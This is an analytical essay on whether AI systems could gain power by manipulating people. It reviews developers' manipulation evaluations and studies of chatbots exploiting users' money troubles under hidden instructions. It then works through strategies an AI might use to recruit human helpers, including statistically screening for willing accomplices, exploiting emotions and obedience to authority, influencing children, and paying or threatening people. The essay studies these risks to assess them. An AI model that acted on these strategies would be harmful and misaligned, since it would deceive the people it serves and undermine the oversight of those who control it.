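Google's manipulation threshold covers people who misuse a model to manipulate others. A separate part of the framework covers models that manipulate their own developers, and whether they could get round basic oversight and undermine human control. For models that reach the manipulation threshold, Google recommends somewhat stronger protection against theft, but not the strongest, because it expects the harm to come relatively slowly and society to be able to defend itself. This reasoning is plausible for propaganda, but less so for a forged message to ten generals.

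To test Gemini 3 Pro, Google recruited 610 people in Britain through an online platform. Some talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a particular view and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured how much people's opinions changed and whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. The chatbot was more effective than the flashcards on most measures, but remained well below the level that would trigger an alert. It was no more effective than the previous model, though it used manipulative techniques more often.

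This kind of test measures beliefs and small acts right after a conversation with a stranger. It is a reasonable match for a campaign to collect signatures, but it reveals little about the influence of an adviser whom a minister has trusted for a year. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) again includes an assessment of harmful manipulation.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers of the most advanced models can comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs, either in large populations or among decision-makers with a lot at stake. It therefore covers manipulation of voters and of an official who approves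 a dangerous system. The AI Act itself also bans some manipulative systems, whether or not they change a person's character. The ban applies to deceptive or subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and that cause significant harm or are likely to.

By contrast, the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside dangers such as biological weapons. thezvi recalls in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a model would have reached the highest level if it could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that went against their natural interest. This threshold covers both beliefs and actions, but it is extremely high. Most of the six threat models need only a few suitable people, so an AI could be very dangerous long before it could convince almost anyone.

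In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company will address it through rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected. Thezvi accepts that society has to respond to many kinds of persuasion, but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from tracking persuasion.

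Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm from a guard connecting a dangerous AI to the internet would probably meet the last condition, while a shift in public opinion that mostly fades within a year probably would not.

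OpenAI still studies part of that second danger under another name. It is researching whether a model could carry out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, and its definition of this ability includes tricking people when the plan requires it. Legal requirements have also brought back harmful manipulation as a risk to assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, lists it among the main risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

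## Ways to influence people without changing their dispositions

An AI that needs people's help but can't change what they want could instead look for people who are already inclined to help, tie its requests to things people care about, or approach them in circumstances where most people obey. It could also pay or threaten them, though none of these methods is reliable.

### Finding people who are already willing

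Suppose one person in 100,000 would gladly help an AI do something that everyone else would refuse to do. An AI that talks with 100 million people would then have 1,000 potential helpers without persuading anyone, but it would still have to find them. If a test based on what people write identifies 90 per cent of the willing and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it will flag 900 helpers and about a million others, so only about one in 1,100 of the people flagged would be willing to help.

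Anyone the AI wrongly flagged as willing could expose it. If it made an improper request to everyone it flagged, including about a million unwilling people, and one in 10,000 of those unwilling people reported it, there would be about 100 reports.

Fraudsters have the same problem, which Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, describes with a formula. Let N be the number of people, d the share who would give in, t the share of those people the fraudster approaches, and f the share of everyone else he approaches. Each success gains him G and each failure costs him C. His expected profit is

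N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C]

With the numbers above, this is positive only if G is more than about 1,100 times C. A fraudster who only sent an email loses almost nothing by failing, but an AI could lose a great deal if its developers would shut it down after a single report.

Repeated testing would help the AI. A second test as accurate as the first would leave 810 helpers and about 10,000 false leads, and a third would leave 729 helpers and about 100 false leads. But this works only if the tests make different mistakes, and all three might wrongly pass the same person, such as a novelist researching a thriller about a rogue AI.

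An AI that needs only a couple of helpers can also be much more selective. In one of Herley's examples, a score ranks a real target above a randomly chosen other person 90 per cent of the time. With that score, if the AI gained 100 times as much from a success as it lost from a failure, it would do best to approach only about 2 of its 1,000 potential helpers, plus roughly 100 other people.

A persuader can also let the most susceptible people identify themselves. Herley suggests that fraudsters make their emails about fortunes in Nigeria absurd to put off everyone except the most gullible, so that they spend time only on those who reply. An AI could similarly drop an odd hint into many conversations and see who takes it up.

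Criminals already screen people in more laborious ways. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in or with romance scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of them victims of trafficking. Workers had to find out a target's job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations. The gangs then dropped anyone who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts, and spent weeks winning the trust of the rest.

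An AI might learn to screen people without anyone intending it, as chatbots did in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). But the researchers had included hints of gullibility in their descriptions of the manipulable simulated users, and the chatbots got feedback on many attempts. An AI looking for accomplices would have few past successes to learn from, and it couldn't risk many failures.

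Selection also can't make a particular person willing to help. If only two engineers can copy a model's weights, finding a thousand willing strangers wouldn't help much. Investigators can pose as recruits, too. If 1,000 decoys gave all the right answers, more than half of the people who passed the AI's tests would be working for the investigators.

### Using what people already care about

A woman who loves her grandson may send money to a stranger if a caller who sounds like him says he is in jail. The caller leaves her love unchanged and gives her a false belief about how to act on it. A manipulator can exploit loyalty, fear and ambition in the same way. An official who wants promotion may approve a system if he thinks his minister wants it approved.

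AI systems will influence people without changing their dispositions when their instructions give them a reason to. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models as advisers to a company's customers. In one case, an airline customer told a model that money was extremely tight and asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The model recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. When hidden instructions told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

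Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money trouble to push what the company wanted. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's choice in at most 2.1 per cent of its replies, so models don't have to behave this way. The customers were invented, so the experiment measured what the models wrote, not whether anyone would have given in.

Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers text for a week with two partners, both of whom the volunteers believed were human. One was a university employee trained in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46 per cent of them and the humans with 18 per cent, or about ten people against four. The gap may be partly because the partners recommended different apps and the employees lacked a real scammer's experience. One volunteer praised the AI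 for making him feel "heard and understood", which people already wanted long before they met it.

This approach is vulnerable because it usually links the request to the feeling through a claim that someone can check. The grandmother can phone her grandson, and the official can ask the minister.

### Circumstances in which people obey

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked volunteers to give a man an electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory test. The shock machine had 30 levels, from 15 to 450 volts (Milgram, 1963). The shocks were fake and the man was an actor, who in most versions protested and screamed as the voltage rose. An experimenter told the volunteers to continue. Psychiatrists who read the plan expected about one person in 800 to give the 450-volt shock. In the standard version, 25 out of 40 did.

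Milgram ran many other versions. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of them, with 740 volunteers, and found that 43.6 per cent went to 450 volts. The share varied greatly with the circumstances.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else gave the shocks while the volunteer read out the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Standard version, with the man screaming in the next room | 25 of 40 |
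| The volunteer had to hold the man's hand on a metal plate | 12 of 40 |
| The experimenter left and gave a phone number | 9 of 40 |
| Two other "volunteers" (actors) refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| The man was a friend or relative of the volunteer | 3 of 20 |
| The volunteer chose the voltage | 1 of 40 |

The volunteers in nearly all these versions were men from the general public, so their characters were probably similar across versions. Character still matters, since some people refused in every version. In a French version staged as a television game show, agreeable and conscientious people gave stronger shocks, which suggests that ordinary virtues can make people easier to exploit.

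For ethical reasons, modern replications usually stop at 150 volts, when the man first demands to be released. *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* found that people were most likely to refuse at this point. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) found that 36 of 40 people in Poland went that far, compared with 31 of 40 among those who had first taught the man the material. That difference could be due to chance. The results show that people still obey at first, but not how many would go to 450 volts.

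Researchers disagree about why people obey. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, argue that people obey because they identify with the authority and its cause, which in Milgram's experiments was science. But the participants don't sound devoted to research in recordings of the sessions. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments*, describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 recordings. None of the participants who went to 450 volts followed the memory test's procedure throughout. They broke its rules in 48 per cent of the rounds, often by reading out the next question while the learner was screaming. Participants who eventually refused to continue broke the rules in 31 per cent of the rounds.

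Grzyb and Dolinski mention another explanation, that people dread confrontation. In versions where volunteers could stop without defying the experimenter to his face, an average of 11 per cent continued to the end, compared with 55 per cent where they couldn't.

If people obey authority mainly because refusing is embarrassing, an AI would have much less power over them, since closing a chat window is not very embarrassing. It would have more if people obey for the sake of a cause, because it can describe a cause in text. Authority can also work at a distance. In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling had an unknown "doctor" telephone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. All but one were ready to give it. But when a 1977 study used a familiar drug and let nurses talk to colleagues, only 2 out of 18 were ready to give it.

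The examples of the nurses' colleagues and the two actors who refused both suggest that a company worried about an AI giving orders to its employees should make sure that employees rarely have to decide alone.

### Starting with children

Some people who expect AI to seek power think it could turn to children, as religions have, if adults proved too hard to influence. Twin studies suggest that parents have little lasting effect on personality, so an AI could not count on raising a generation of unusually obedient adults. But children learn their language, much of their knowledge, and usually their religion from the people around them. An AI that talked to millions of children every day could affect what they believe about history or whether they trust AI.

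Beliefs that people acquire this way can last for decades. The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found in German surveys from 1996 and 2006 that people who had grown up under the Nazis were two to three times as likely as the population as a whole to be committed antisemites. The effect was largest in districts that had supported antisemitic parties before 1914, so even a government that controlled schools, youth groups and radio was most persuasive where it could build on existing prejudice.

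An AI that shaped a child's dispositions would have to wait years to benefit. A girl who is six today won't be guarding a data centre for about 20 years, and by then she will have had friends, teachers and probably several other AIs. Parents and lawmakers also watch what reaches children more closely than what reaches adults. A child could be useful sooner by typing in a parent's password, but the AI could trick her into doing that without changing her dispositions.

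### Payment and threats

An AI with money can find helpers with little effort, because people who want the money will apply. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks in the physical world. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that hiring a person gives an agent that person's physical abilities, such as driving a car or carrying a parcel, which it could use to commit crimes.

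Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 job advertisements on the site. The median pay was $25 per worker, and the median advertisement attracted 29 applications. Some jobs involved creating fraudulent accounts or impersonating someone. A third of the advertisements came through channels built for software, although a person may have been behind any of them. Applicants could hardly have known whether an employer was a person or software, because the site's data listed nearly all employers as human.

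There is less evidence that the work got done. Employers had marked only 37 of the jobs as completed, and 35 of those had no record of a worker filling the position. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) found no general system that lets agents recruit people, pay them and check their work. Simple screening would also stop some of the abuse. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven rules, which flagged 52 of the advertisements with one false alarm.

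Another weakness of payment is that somebody else can offer more. One user of a prediction market promised to try hard to settle a bet as "no", and invited the other users to spend a month persuading them to settle it as "yes". Threats of bad ratings didn't work, but pledges of about $4,000 to charity, along with a lot of pestering, did. However, as one side tried harder, the other side pushed back harder.

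Threats require no money, but they make enemies of the people threatened. A blackmailed man has a strong reason to go to the police once he thinks they can protect him, while someone who enjoys being paid may keep quiet for years.

### Drugs, implants and genes

Drugs and electrodes work whether or not the person understands or believes anything, so they aren't persuasion, and the failure of talk and prayer to change dispositions can't show what drugs and electrodes could do. Their important limit is that, so far, they can't change a disposition very precisely.

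In 1972, the American psychiatrist Robert Heath and a colleague reported trying to change a gay man's sexual orientation with brain stimulation. They used electrodes to repeatedly stimulate a part of his brain linked to pleasure, showed him films of men and women having sex, and arranged for him to have sex with a female prostitute. He later had an affair with a woman, but he also had sex with men again. We can't conclude from this case that his attraction changed, because it involved one patient and no comparison, and the investigator was eager for success.

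Surgeons routinely implant electrodes in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease, and occasionally to treat psychiatric disorders. The stimulation sometimes changes a preference by accident. A Dutch man treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder developed a passion for Johnny Cash's music, which disappeared whenever the stimulator was off. Nobody would know where to place an electrode to produce a particular musical taste.

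Drugs are harder to target because they reach the whole brain. In 2005, researchers reported that a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin made people more trusting with money. A much larger replication in 2020 found no such effect overall.

Genetic change looks even less promising as a way to control adults. Doctors can correct a single faulty gene in some diseases, but personality depends on more than a thousand known variants with tiny effects, and an adult's brain has already developed. More precise control seems possible in principle, since researchers can make male mice attack or try to mate by activating particular cells deep in the brain. But they first have to alter those cells genetically and run an optical fibre into the animal's head.

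### Whether such power would come too late

The LessWrong commenter who raised conversion therapy expects technology to eventually be able to rewrite people's preferences, but only after the danger of an AI catastrophe has passed. The first part of this forecast looks reasonable given the state of brain science. Today's methods need a surgeon or a prescription, and their effects on character are unpredictable. AI might speed up the research considerably, but someone would still have to treat the people whose preferences were to be changed. An AI that could implant electrodes in its opponents' brains would already have a great deal of power over them.

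Influence over people could still come early enough to matter. Fraudsters already get people to act against their own interests, and software can already advertise for workers.

The commenter also assumes that by then humanity will be either ruined or permanently safe. But a government or an AI could seize power and hold it insecurely for decades, with its subjects still hoping to overthrow it. A reliable way to change what people want would arrive in time to help such a ruler keep power.
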